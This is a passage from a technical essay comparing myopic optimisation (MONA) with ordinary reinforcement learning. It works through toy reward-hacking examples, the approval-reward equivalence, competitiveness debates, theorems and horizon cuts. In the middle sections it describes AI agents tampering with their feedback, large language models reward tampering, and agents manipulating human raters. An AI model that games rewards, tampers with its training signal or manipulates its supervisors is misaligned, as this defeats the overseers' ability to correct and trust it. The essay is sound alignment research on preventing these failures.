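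Suppose a supervisor who believes the faulty counter gives the repair agent approvals of 9.8, 9.9 and 10 along the hack, and 1 for delivering in any state. With γ = 1, the formula gives:

| Action | Approval | Highest approval in the next state | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| set up in A | 9.8 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| set up in B | 9.9 | 10 | −0.1 |
| trigger in C | 10 | 0 (episode over) | 10 |
| deliver in any state | 1 | 0 (episode over) | 1 |

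These are the rewards the repair agent started with, including the wrong one. An ordinary RL agent trained on them and a myopic agent trained on the approvals will both set up twice and trigger. The formula also works for other discount factors. At γ = 0.9, it turns the three approvals into rewards of 0.89, 0.9 and 10, and the hack is still the best policy.

Both sides accept the algebra. Farquhar and colleagues write that approval is, mathematically, a kind of reward. Shah accepts that a supervisor who could give perfect approval could also give perfect rewards, at least when there are few actions to choose from. The number of actions matters because the formula uses the highest approval in the next state, so someone has to check every action there. Ngo concedes that this isn't always possible, for example when actions can vary continuously. The same difficulty arises for a language model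 whose next action could be any page of code. Ngo still expects that anyone who can calculate approvals that include all the relevant later effects could find a very nearly equivalent reward function.

He concludes that myopic training doesn't inherently affect whether an agent learns dangerous long-term behaviour. If planning ahead helps an ordinary agent reach states with high rewards, it also helps a myopic agent work out which actions have high Q-values.

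### What does the equivalence leave out?

Turner pointed out that the formula works only if rewards can depend on actions. Suppose the repair agent can deliver a job in two ways that lead to the same state, and the supervisor rates one 1 and the other 0.5. A reward that depends only on the resulting state would be the same for both, so it can't reproduce the supervisor's preference.

Designers could avoid this by recording the last action as part of the state, so it doesn't defeat the equivalence. But it makes the equivalence less useful to Ngo, who argues that the great advantage of reward functions is that the supervisor can mostly just reward good outcomes. A reward function that reproduces approval of particular actions often couldn't be that simple.

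Turner's other reply was that if the equivalence showed that approval leads to power-seeking, it would show the same for random approval. Suppose that someone assigns every action a random approval between 0 and 1, and the agent takes whichever action scores highest. Some reward function makes this policy optimal too, but nobody would expect a random policy to seek power. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so the existence of an equivalent reward is not evidence of how a policy behaves.

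Turner's earlier mathematical work gives conditions under which the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions do tend to seek power. The repair example shows how random rewards differ from random approvals. An episode can end with delivery in A, B or C, or with triggering in C. If each ending has an independent random reward and setting up carries no penalty, each is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require setting up in A, so ordinary RL leads the agent to do that three times out of four. If the individual actions get random approvals instead, setting up in A gets the higher approval only half the time. Unlike random approvals, random rewards favour the action that keeps more endings open, which is roughly what Turner means by power.

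This answers the claim that the equivalence alone makes approval dangerous, but it leaves Ngo's worry about useful agents unresolved, because a supervisor who wants good results won't give random approvals and will probably score an action higher if it opens up valuable options. Turner concluded that any argument about maximising approval has to use specific facts about how the supervisor decides what to approve.

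Shah thinks the errors people make in practice are what matter. We can see why by converting to rewards the approval table whose only mistake is a 10 for the trigger. Setting up in A still converts to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the trigger to 10. But setting up in B now converts to 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. The equivalent reward function contains the same faulty 10 as the original reward function, but also a penalty in B that nearly cancels it. An ordinary agent trained on these rewards would deliver in A, as the equivalence requires.

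A designer would be very unlikely to write that reward function directly. One who didn't know about the fault in C would have no reason to put a penalty of 9.1 on the step before it, and one who did know would correct the 10. An easy mistake in giving approval therefore corresponds to a very odd combination of rewards, and it takes three wrong approvals to match an easy mistake in writing rewards. Approval and reward can express the same policies, but a careless supervisor is likely to end up with different policies depending on which one they use.

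Shah also asked why anyone would convert approval into reward. An approval score already includes an action's later effects, so the credit assignment is done. The conversion removes that information, and the agent then has to work it out again. In the earlier Q-learning example, the agent needed three passes through the hack before its estimate for setting up in A reached 9.8. A myopic learner that receives 9.8 as approval has the right figure after trying the action once. In Shah's terms, the myopic learner can use supervised learning on a fixed signal, whereas in Q-learning the target keeps changing as the agent's other estimates change.

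Ngo agrees that myopic training would work better than ordinary training if approvals were merely converted into rewards. He thinks ordinary training becomes worthwhile when the supervisor can use later rewards to correct earlier misjudgements, for example by judging a speech after seeing how the audience reacted.

Researchers still disagree about whether people make safer errors with approval. Ngo thinks that people naturally judge by outcomes, and that they can easily give approval only in tasks where it is already clear what the agent should do. Shah says that people mostly follow habits and learned rules, and predict consequences only when something is new to them. He observes that most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five, and he doubts that they reach this judgment by comparing outcomes.

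Some evidence suggests that people look ahead when they give ordinary feedback. Farquhar and colleagues cite research in which people's feedback to learning agents often showed foresight. They also cite work that models such feedback as an advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do. This supports Shah's view that people give something like approval without special effort. But these studies weren't about reward hacking, so they don't show that mistakes in such feedback are small or independent.

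### What if the agent can change its own feedback?

Ngo acknowledges that the equivalence depends on the agent being unable to influence the training setup. If the agent can tamper with the feedback, by overwriting a score or altering the program that calculates it, myopic and ordinary training may differ sharply.

Suppose an agent can sometimes raise its score by tampering with it. Ordinary RL reinforces the steps that lead up to those opportunities, so the agent learns to seek them out. A myopic agent may learn that tampering raises its score when an opportunity arises, but training gives it no systematic reason to create one. Ngo thinks a myopic agent would learn to tamper consistently only if it used a much more specific method than overwriting the current score with a high number, such as changing how the approval function scores a group of closely related states.

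Myopia doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with the present score. Christiano had suggested that if Arthur learned from examples of Hugh's ratings, he would not try to manipulate them. A reader replied that Arthur might learn that any action that takes over the rating input gets a 1, and then choose such an action even when looking only one step ahead. A later proposal, decoupled approval, addresses this by asking for feedback on an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out, so that an action can't raise its own score. Farquhar and colleagues say it has a similar aim to MONA but needs stronger assumptions.

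Ngo accepts that myopia makes a difference here but doubts that it matters much in practice. Even basic precautions would make it hard to find and change the training code, so an agent is very unlikely to do so by accident while exploring. An agent that does manage it must have understood what it was doing and intended to do it. For the tampering to become a serious problem, the agent would also have to stop people from shutting it down. Ngo concludes that the thing to prevent is the intention to tamper, which existed before any reward for tampering could have reinforced it.

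Ngo considers another way the type of training might matter. An agent that learns how its training works may draw conclusions about what it ought to want, just as some people who learned about evolution began to justify behaviour by its contribution to fitness. Ngo doubts this would have much effect, because an agent able to understand its own training would already have largely settled goals. He calls this whole line of thought very speculative.

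The argument from exploration has become weaker since 2020 because it fits agents that explore at random, and language models don't. Farquhar and colleagues cite several demonstrations of reward tampering and related behaviour in large language models. Such a model might tamper in one episode out of a thousand without any settled intention to do so. Ordinary RL could then reinforce the whole sequence of steps that made the tampering possible, making a rare behaviour common. Myopic training would reinforce only the steps that themselves scored higher. Training can therefore affect how often the agent tries again, even if it rarely creates the first attempt.

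Ngo also admits that his argument fails if manipulating people counts as tampering. There are many ways to influence a human rater, and an agent can easily find a mild one by chance. Ordinary RL would then reinforce it, which might change the agent's long-term goals. He finds this argument for myopia somewhat persuasive, but he leans towards thinking that a competitive myopic agent would have the same problem, because its supervisor would have to forecast the manipulative outputs to score the steps that lead to them.

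## What does myopia cost in competitiveness?

Competitiveness is how close a safer method comes to the performance and cost of the best unrestricted one. It matters because developers are unlikely to adopt a method that leaves them with much weaker agents. Ngo doubts that a competitive myopic agent would be any safer, and his argument starts from the work its supervisor would have to do. Under myopic training, the supervisor has to predict a good outcome, whereas under ordinary RL the supervisor only has to recognise one once it has happened.

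Ngo's example is an agent that sends an email whose value nobody can judge yet. In ordinary RL, the supervisor can give the email a reward of 0 and wait. If the reply shows that the email worked, the supervisor rewards the agent then, and the algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to choose the email's reward when the agent sends it, because the algorithm won't credit that action with later rewards.

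The difference is larger for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A few lines of code can check who has won a game of Go, and AlphaGo learned on its own which moves lead to wins. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its designers had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training it. He concludes that a myopic supervisor must foresee every mechanism the agent should learn to use, and so must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

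Farquhar and colleagues, who designed MONA, accept much of this. In a blog post about the method, they write that most of RL's power normally comes from adding up later rewards, which MONA removes. In return for safety, they give up agents with incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good, and they think the trade is probably worthwhile for sufficiently superhuman systems.

### Move 37

Their standard example of such a plan is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee. The move baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say a human supervisor could not have predicted how much the move would help, so a MONA agent would find it difficult or impossible to learn.

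They add that the move was good because the reward in Go is exactly right. Where the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be a real discovery, or it could have led to an unfamiliar state that the reward function scores wrongly. A supervisor can't reliably tell these cases apart, and may not even notice that the question arises.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 is a good example. In the video of the match, Lee returns to the board and thinks hard about the move, and the commentators find it unusual but seem to follow the idea. Filan thinks a top player of the time might have rated it highly, though a strong amateur would not. He finds better examples in the opening, where Go programs have played moves that looked bad to people until they followed the game about ten moves further. Ten moves is a small part of a typical game of about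 200, so a supervisor with modest lookahead could often have approved of these moves too.

Lindner, the MONA co-author Filan was interviewing, agreed that a team of experts debating Move 37 might have come to approve of it. He still expects a myopic agent to miss some exceptional moves. But he thinks it could become significantly superhuman, because people can judge moves much better than they can invent them. He sees the same gap in research, where he often reads a student's proposal and recognizes that it is excellent, though he would never have thought of it himself.

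That answers part of Ngo's argument. A supervisor only needs to recognise good actions when the agent proposes them, not come up with them. But the supervisor still has to recognise them before seeing the result, and people have had centuries to learn what a promising position looks like in Go.

### Does someone have to predict anyway?

Shah's first reply to Ngo was that nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action, so on tasks that long, someone has to predict which actions will turn out well. If the agent makes the predictions, the designers need a reason to trust that it will choose actions they would consider good, and Shah thought nobody had a good way to establish that trust. That leaves the supervisor to make the predictions, perhaps with the agent's help.

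Ought is a research organisation that built its work around supervising steps of reasoning. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* makes a related argument about tasks where outcomes are not available for training, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. On these tasks, myopic training should be almost as competitive as ordinary RL, because ordinary RL has no outcomes to learn from either.

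Ngo agreed that any method of training agents to make plans lasting years or decades would require some foresight from the supervisor. He also excluded from his objection agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. One commenter pointed out that some people who favour myopia want to use AI systems mainly as advisers or as parts of a larger system, so the myopic part wouldn't need to be competitive at acting alone. Ngo's objection concerns tasks whose results arrive within minutes or months. He expects almost all ordinary RL to take place in simulation, where playing an episode to its end takes few resources. Once an agent is in use, its designers can still reward it for the consequences of what it did a week or a month before. Many mistakes show up much sooner, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and has to go back.

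Waiting can help a supervisor judge even the agent's reasoning. Suppose the supervisor can read that reasoning and wants to discourage manipulative plans. If the plan changes a good deal once the supervisor starts paying more attention, that is evidence that the original plan was manipulative, and an ordinary RL supervisor can then penalise it.

Shah's second reply was that a myopic supervisor can wait for the outcome too. Ngo agreed that this arrangement, semi-myopia, would reduce the loss of competitiveness, although it gives up some protection against manipulation. It still lacks automatic credit assignment, so the supervisor has to decide by hand how much each action contributed.

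How serious that loss is depends on how well algorithms assign credit over long tasks. Ngo said he would consider myopia more competitive if credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck for RL. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports better performance on mathematics from feedback on each step than from feedback on the final result alone. But OpenAI used this feedback to train a model that picked the best of many finished solutions, and didn't use RL to train the model that wrote them. The result therefore supports the value of judging steps, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without credit from later rewards.

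By contrast, the 2025 paper *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from step scores, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the episode. The proof makes standard assumptions about coverage, roughly that the training data already include the situations and choices that matter for a good policy. Under those assumptions, credit assignment isn't a fundamental bottleneck. But an agent that hasn't yet found the good route doesn't satisfy them, and on a very long task even a polynomial factor can mean much more data.

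### Building a stronger supervisor

Ngo concluded that the supervisor must be more capable than the agent. This did not worry Shah, because two well-known proposals aim to provide such a supervisor. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. The person and the copies together are slower than one copy but more capable, so their judgements can train a better model, whose copies then help the person answer harder questions. In debate, each agent can be seen as supervised by the judge together with the opposing agent, which has an incentive to point out its mistakes.

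Developers would still want the agent, because the supervisor is too slow to use for everyday work. The agent could become superhuman while staying below the level of its supervisor. It could also produce strategies that surprise everyone, as long as the supervisor could have come up with them. Shah conceded that if developers want an agent more capable than its supervisor, they are relying on the agent to generalise well, and he saw little reason to expect myopic training to be better at that than ordinary RL.

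Ngo considers amplification an important line of research, but he would rather have an amplified supervisor give rewards. A supervisor that can correct itself after seeing results can put less effort into each judgement. This would save a lot of resources, because he expects evaluation to use far more of them than any other part of amplification. He also expects a judge in a debate about what to do next to benefit greatly from seeing what happened afterwards. A better supervisor makes myopic agents more capable, but it also improves ordinary RL, so it doesn't necessarily close the gap between them.

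Close supervision can also take a lot of compute. A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues sketched a training run for a computer-using agent. The agent takes a trillion small actions of about ten tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), and three models write 10,000 tokens of debate about every action. The debates would contain a thousand times as much text as the actions.

Shah replied that an agent this weak wouldn't need debate, and that a person or a single language model could supervise it. He also suggested much larger steps, of perhaps a hundred such actions, which would make even the full debate only ten times as long as the agent's own output. To avoid careless errors, he would let the supervisor see the immediate result of each step, such as the page that opens after a click. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, since it would sometimes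 click the wrong link and have to go back. He took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

Another commenter proposed that human raters should reward understandability as well as progress. A rater would score a correct leap they can't follow below a series of smaller steps to the same conclusion. An agent trained this way would be slower by design, and it might not solve problems that don't break down into small steps.

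Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from very expensive sources, including prediction markets, tournaments and whole research projects. These would be far too slow to use while an agent is working, but designers could use them in training. Filan asked whether myopic training might save money, since the algorithm doesn't have to pass later rewards back to earlier actions. Lindner thought it would save some computation but said approval is expensive to produce, and the two agreed that this expense might outweigh the saving.

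Hubinger suggested avoiding scoring consequences by using imitative amplification, which only trains the model to answer more like an amplified person. That person never has to forecast what the model's answer would achieve. In Hubinger's view, a myopic agent could therefore do well on long tasks without anyone specifying its objective in terms of long-term results.

Shah asked how this differed from having a supervisor who predicts well, since the amplified person presumably chooses actions because they serve long-term goals. Hubinger answered that the person only ever considers the effects of their own actions, not those of the model. That difference may be important for safety, but it seems to make competitiveness harder to achieve, because the person has to find a good action as well as recognise one. Ngo accepted that imitation was in principle an exception to his argument, but he didn't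 expect imitative amplification to compete with other machine learning techniques.

### What two theorems establish

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about how well a MONA agent can perform. Here γ = 1, and V(s) is the expected return from state s when a given policy takes all the remaining actions. In both theorems, the approval that MONA adds to the immediate reward equals the expected value of V in the next state. The theorems differ in which policy's return V measures.

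In the first theorem, V is the value function of an optimal policy, so the sum of reward and approval is the optimal Q-function. A policy that takes the action with the highest optimal Q-value in every state is optimal, so optimising one step at a time loses no performance. Working backwards shows why. The agent's last action is the best one available, the action before it is the best given an optimal ending, and so on to the start.

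Farquhar and colleagues call this an existence proof, but it assumes a supervisor who knows the optimal future value of every action, and such a supervisor has already solved the task. "Optimal" also means optimal under the reward function as written, so with the faulty counter, the repair agent would still learn the hack. With such a supervisor, myopia does not reduce performance, but it does not make the agent safer either.

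The second theorem is closer to a realistic case. V is now the value function of an expert who may be far from optimal. In each state, the agent picks the action that would give the highest expected return if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own choice is among the available actions, so replacing it with the agent's choice can't lower the expected return. The same holds for every later step, so when the agent makes all the decisions, its expected return from any state is at least as high as the expert's.

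Perfect imitation would only match the expert. Farquhar and colleagues call imitation a zero-step improvement on the expert and MONA a one-step improvement. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum improvement or limit how far the agent may fall short of ordinary RL.

We can see both in the repair example by changing one assumption. Suppose the 10 in C is correct, because the trigger completes ten jobs by a method nobody has thought of. The expert doesn't know the method and always delivers, so every state is worth 1 to the expert.

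| State | Score for delivering | Score for the other action | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 (set up) | delivers |
| B | 1 | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 (set up) | delivers |
| C | 1 | 10 (trigger) | triggers |

The agent does as well as the expert in A and B and much better in C, as the theorem guarantees. But every episode starts in A, so the agent earns 1, while ordinary RL would earn 9.8. The agent would still earn 1 if the new method were worth 1,000. All the scores in the table would be the same if the reward of 10 were a mistake, so the training keeps the agent away from that reward whether or not it is correct.

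The supervisor could recover the loss by learning from the agent. Once the supervisor knows that the agent triggers in C, C is worth 10 and setting up in B gets 9.9. After another round, B is worth 9.9, setting up in A gets 9.8, and the agent takes the whole route. Policy iteration algorithms in RL work this way. This process would recover the hack just as reliably, and it requires a supervisor who accounts for what the agent's actions actually earn.

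The theorems also assume exact approvals. If every approval may be wrong by up to ε, the agent can prefer a worse action only when the supervisor has overrated it or underrated the best one, so the agent loses at most 2ε per choice and 2εT over T choices. In a 200-move game of Go, the agent makes about 100 moves. If approvals are accurate to within one percentage point of the chance of winning, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2, which is more than the difference between a certain win and a certain loss. To guarantee a loss of no more than ten percentage points, the approvals would have to be accurate to within a twentieth of a point. This is a worst case, and many errors won't change which action is rated highest, but nearly correct approvals don't guarantee a nearly optimal agent.

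Filan proposed an experiment that would measure directly how much myopia reduces competitiveness. Researchers would train a Go program myopically, using a weaker program's position estimates as approval. The weaker program would be about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional. The theorem guarantees that an ideally trained agent would be at least as good as the weaker program. The experiment would show how much better the agent gets and how far it stays below AlphaGo. Lindner liked the idea and thought people outside Google DeepMind could do it with the open-source versions of AlphaGo.

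### What the supervisor doesn't know

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the most pessimistic estimate of how much myopia reduces competitiveness. Byrnes wrote most of it about process-based supervision before MONA had a name, and Shah later confirmed that they are the same idea. Byrnes imagines two companies, one that uses this kind of training and one that is free to build the most powerful AI it can, and asks how much more powerful the second company's AI would be. He expects the difference to be very large for AI capable of transforming the world, possibly so large that the myopic AI couldn't do anything significant. For the AIs that existed when he was writing, he thought myopic training might not reduce their power and might even increase it, because they weren't very good at working things out or learning from their mistakes.

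Byrnes begins by arguing that a fully myopic worker would be odd. Even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss. Byrnes compares the myopic agent to someone who writes each email convinced that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. The agent isn't trying to make the project succeed, so any progress depends on the boss's ability to pick out the steps that advance it.

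The boss often lacks the context to judge the agent's proposals. Suppose the agent is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. That may be an excellent question, but only someone who knows the design in detail could tell. The scoring has to pick this proposal out from a thousand or a million similar ones, of which it may be the only one that helps, so it isn't enough for the boss to find it reasonable. Byrnes expects such a project to go worse than if the boss had done all the work herself, unless each review amounts to redoing much of the project.

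This is consistent with the theorem that a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. The theorem assumes that the supervisor knows the expert's correct value for every action in every state, where a state includes everything that affects what happens next. In Byrnes's example, the state includes knowledge that the agent has built up during the project and the boss doesn't have, so her approval is only a guess at those values.

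Byrnes sees a similar problem when the agent needs to learn something. Suppose an agent designing a laser sensor for cars reports that it is unsure about a safety standard and asks to buy the document for $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the agent is in fact unsure. The supervisor can't check that without looking inside the agent, and the training favours whatever request sounds best, honest or not. The supervisor can reward purchases that would clear up her own uncertainty, but the agent may be confused about different things.

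Nobody who replied to Byrnes addressed this estimate, but some later suggestions for MONA would reduce the problem. Shah assumes a supervisor who sees the trajectory so far, and larger steps would let the agent finish a whole investigation before anyone scores it. MONA also allows the agent to give explanations, which would supply context but can mislead. Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does during its lifetime, says that his conclusions might not apply to language models, and worries that there are good counterarguments he didn't try hard enough to find.

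### When is a short horizon cheap?

Counting more future rewards does not always make an agent perform better on the reward function, although counting every reward in the episode does so by definition. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses once between two routes and then receives three rewards. The upper route brings 1, −10 and 100, and the lower route brings −1, 10 and −100.

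| Rewards counted | Upper route | Lower route | Agent's choice | Return it then gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | upper | 91 |

The agent that counts one reward does perfectly, but only by luck. Lindner told Filan that because of this example, his team hadn't found assumptions that they were happy with and that gave strong guarantees. They would have to assume that things which look good early rarely turn out badly. Filan suggested modelling each reward as a random variation on the one before it, so that looking further ahead would normally better predict the distant future. Lindner thought this was better than anything his team had come up with, though they hadn't worked out the details.

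Where early rewards tend to predict later ones, a short horizon reduces performance only slightly. It can even help if the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. If the agent predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten steps in a row right about 60% of the time, and fifty steps only about 8%. If it plans far ahead on such predictions, it may choose an action to prepare for a future that won't happen. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2016 work by Nan Jiang and co-authors on short horizons as a protection against overfitting, in which a policy fits chance patterns in its limited data and then does worse in new situations. They also cite Ching-An Cheng and co-authors, who in 2021 combined a short horizon with heuristic guidance about what lies beyond it to improve exploration and learning, an approach that formally resembles approval.

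Neither line of work was about wrongly specified rewards, and the benefit that Jiang and co-authors studied doesn't automatically carry over to MONA. An agent that ignores the distant future avoids errors in predicting it. Under MONA, the supervisor makes those predictions, which also get worse the further ahead they look. MONA improves performance only if the supervisor predicts better than the agent could learn to.

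### What developers use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method that trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, is already close to MONA. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that developers typically optimise for a single response. The person rating an answer usually judges how useful it seems, without waiting to see what the user does with it. So myopic training can produce a competitive product when a task fits into one response.

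Training for longer tasks usually works differently. Lindner said that developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often give a reward only at the end. He said that when developers do reward individual steps, they typically still optimise the sum of those rewards. Farquhar and colleagues described a trend towards multi-step RL for AI systems based on language models.

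In January 2025 the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it for the systems of the time. They thought those systems could do only limited harm, and that developers should first improve their monitoring and correct reward hacking where they found it. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which can leave behind the bacteria that resist it. They said MONA may become necessary, though not sufficient, once people can no longer detect or correct important kinds of reward hacking.

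Later that year Lindner sounded more hopeful, telling Filan that MONA might plausibly improve performance in the near term, because the rewards in his team's experiments were faulty and the myopic agents did better by the true measure. He didn't claim that MONA could match outcome-based RL at its best with a well-specified reward. He wanted an agent good enough for work such as automating alignment research, with much less risk.

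Filan compared MONA with quantilization, which limits optimisation by having the agent aim for a result that is good by some standard, such as the 90th percentile, rather than for the highest possible reward. He guessed that quantilization would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner saw no clear winner, because designers can adjust both methods to trade safety against performance.

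He most wanted to see realistic tests, because nobody would build a coding agent the way his team had built theirs. When his team began, language models were too weak to explore sensible strategies in complicated settings, but he expected realistic tests to be much easier by 2025. For a research agent, he suggested letting it work for about an hour and then judging whether its approach is good, whereas ordinary RL might let it work for a day and score the final result.

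## Does cutting off the trajectory block plans longer than the cut?

In a 2020 exchange with Ngo, Shah suggested that anyone worried about an agent manipulating its supervisor over N actions should evaluate its trajectory before it runs that long. Ngo replied that even this isn't enough, because an agent whose trajectories stop short of N actions can still make N-step plans to reach incorrectly rewarded states.

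Shah's rule requires designers to know roughly how long the shortest hack is, since a cut after ten actions won't stop a hack that takes four. Ngo's main objection is that the supervisor's forecasts can bring the later steps of a plan into the score for its first step. But a cut can also fail without any forecasts, when the scores are fixed numbers, as in the repair example. In that case, whether it fails depends on how the training algorithm makes the cut and what happens afterwards.

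### Rolling windows and hard cuts

Designers can cut off a trajectory in two ways. With a rolling window, the episode continues, but each action gets credit only for the few rewards that follow it. With a hard cut, the episode ends after a fixed number of actions.

The repair agent's hack takes three actions, two set-up steps at −0.1 each and then the trigger with its faulty 10, so N is 3. In A, a rolling window gives these results:

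| Rewards counted | Delivering in A | Setting up in A | Choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | deliver |
| 2 | 1 | at most −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 | deliver |
| 3 | 1 | −0.1 − 0.1 + 10 = 9.8 | set up |

A hard cut after one, two or three actions leads to the same choices in A. In this simple case Shah's rule works, and any cut shorter than the hack keeps the agent away from it.

The two kinds of cut differ once the agent is in B. An agent with a rolling window of two rewards still heads for the trigger from there. Under a hard cut after two actions, an agent that has come from A has only one action left, so it delivers. The rolling window therefore only discourages the agent from starting the hack, while the hard cut prevents it from finishing a hack that starts in A. The hard cut also rules out any legitimate job that takes more than two actions.

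Hard cuts cause another problem, because an agent that knows when the episode will end has no incentive to take later outcomes into account. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping leads to a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. An agent that is given the remaining time learns to stay until the last step and then jump.

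They found similar behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to travel as far as it can. With episodes of 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. So a hard cut removes the incentive to avoid later damage as well as the incentive to work towards later rewards.

### Reaching the hack by accident

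Suppose setting up in A also tidies the workshop, and the designers reward this, so the step earns 1.2 instead of −0.1. An agent that plans two actions ahead compares 1 for delivering with 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 for setting up and then delivering, so it moves to B with no plan to use the trigger. In B, the trigger is within its two-action window, and −0.1 + 10 = 9.9 is more than the 1 for delivering. The agent therefore completes a three-action hack without ever planning more than two actions ahead.

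With a window of k rewards, an agent can take only the last k actions of a hack for the sake of the hack's reward. It has to take the earlier ones for some other reason. A fully myopic agent would also move to B for the reward of 1.2, but it would deliver there, because the second set-up step has a reward of only −0.1.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem in an appendix to the MONA paper. An agent that looks M steps ahead can still find a longer hack if the preparations for it also earn a high reward within M steps, so they couldn't straightforwardly prove that myopia rules out any particular class of hacks. Their theorem about incentives still holds, because it concerns what the agent has reason to control when it makes a single decision. The agent in A has no reason to care about C, even though it ends up there.

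They reply that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one. Long hacks that look good but are undesirable are hard to find in the real world, and they think a myopic agent is highly unlikely to find and exploit one without explicit planning.

The repair example supports this reply in one respect, because a hack that the agent is working towards can be harder to disrupt than one it reaches by accident. If each set-up step gave a reward of −3 instead of −0.1, ordinary RL would still favour the hack, since −3 − 3 + 10 = 4 is more than 1. The accidental hack depends on the reward for tidying. If the designers remove that reward, the agent with a two-reward window goes back to delivering in A, even if nobody has noticed the faulty trigger.

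Accidents also become less likely as the hack gets longer relative to the window. Suppose each early step independently has a one in ten chance of being worth taking for its own sake. A ten-action hack under a window of two needs eight such steps, so the chance of an accident is one in a hundred million. Under a window of nine it needs one, so the chance is one in ten.

But the assumption of independence is doubtful. Some steps, such as getting access to more files or computing power, help with many short tasks and many hacks. If the rewards for short tasks favour one such step, they may favour several. Farquhar and colleagues' reply is therefore least convincing for hacks that begin by gathering general-purpose resources.

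In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues also argue that short hacks are less worrying because designers can choose a step size that limits the impact of a single step. They expect a single-step hack to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour. This partly applies to accidental hacks, because the agent deliberately pursues only the part of the hack that fits into its window. But that part may be the dangerous one if the earlier steps have already put the agent in a powerful position.

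Shortening the window doesn't always make such accidents less likely. In the two-route example from Farquhar and colleagues, the upper route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100. If the 100 is a faulty score, an agent that counts only one reward takes this route to the wrongly rewarded state because the first step happens to be rewarded. An agent that counts two rewards avoids the route because of the −10, so the longer horizon is safer in this case.

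A hard cut handles accidents better. If every episode starts in A and ends after two actions, the agent that gets 1.2 for tidying will set up, deliver and earn 2.2, and no episode will last long enough for it to use the trigger.

### How later choices affect earlier ones

The agent that planned two actions ahead expected to deliver in B and then did something else. A trained policy doesn't make that mistake, because the algorithm adds up the rewards the policy actually earns. Once the policy has learned to set up in B, setting up in A scores 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 instead of 2.2. This is only slightly more than the 1 for delivering, but it is enough that the trained agent also completes the hack.

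If tidying makes the first step worth 0.5, the two agents act differently. The planner expects 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it moves to B and goes on to the trigger. For the trained agent, setting up in A scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it delivers in A. If someone then corrected the trigger's reward to 0, the trained agent would deliver in B, so setting up in A would score 1.5 and the agent would move to B. A reward outside the window therefore determines what the trained agent does in A, and here it keeps the agent away from the hack.

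This is the coupling that Farquhar and colleagues consider hard to predict but probably more benign than ordinary optimisation. It can also work the other way. Suppose that the first set-up step earns 1.2 again, and that B now offers an honest long job as well, which costs 2 at first and brings in 5 on the next step. A trained agent with a two-reward window then behaves as follows:

| Reward for the trigger | Best choice in B | Score for setting up in A | Choice in A |
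|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | long job, −2 + 5 = 3 | 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 | deliver |
| 10 (faulty) | set up, −0.1 + 10 = 9.9 | 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | set up |

With the correct reward, the agent would start the long job in B, and the low immediate reward for doing so deters the agent from going there. The faulty reward leads it to choose an action in B with a higher immediate reward, which makes B look better from A. So the agent takes the first step of the hack because of a reward that its window in A never includes.

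The example is contrived, since it needs both the reward for tidying and the long job. Nobody has measured how often coupling does harm in realistic training. But the example shows that a two-reward window can't guarantee that the third reward has no influence. A window with a single reward avoids the problem, because the score for an action then doesn't depend on later choices.

### Estimates that reach past the cut

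Designers often use short training episodes for an agent that they want to work for much longer. Frequent restarts expose it to more varied situations. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent trained in this way will wrongly treat the time limit as the end of the task, and they recommend adding an estimate of the value still to come whenever the limit stops an episode. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping. If k actions remain before the cut, the value of a state s becomes

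v(s) = expected [discounted rewards up to the cut + γᵏ × v(state at the cut)]

This is the value without a cut, split into two parts. For the repair agent with γ = 1 and a hard cut after two actions, setting up twice from A is worth −0.1 − 0.1 + v(C). Since v(C) = 10, the total is 9.8, the same as if the episode had run to the end.

Even a cut after every single action may not help. Suppose that training episodes start at random in A, B or C and last one action:

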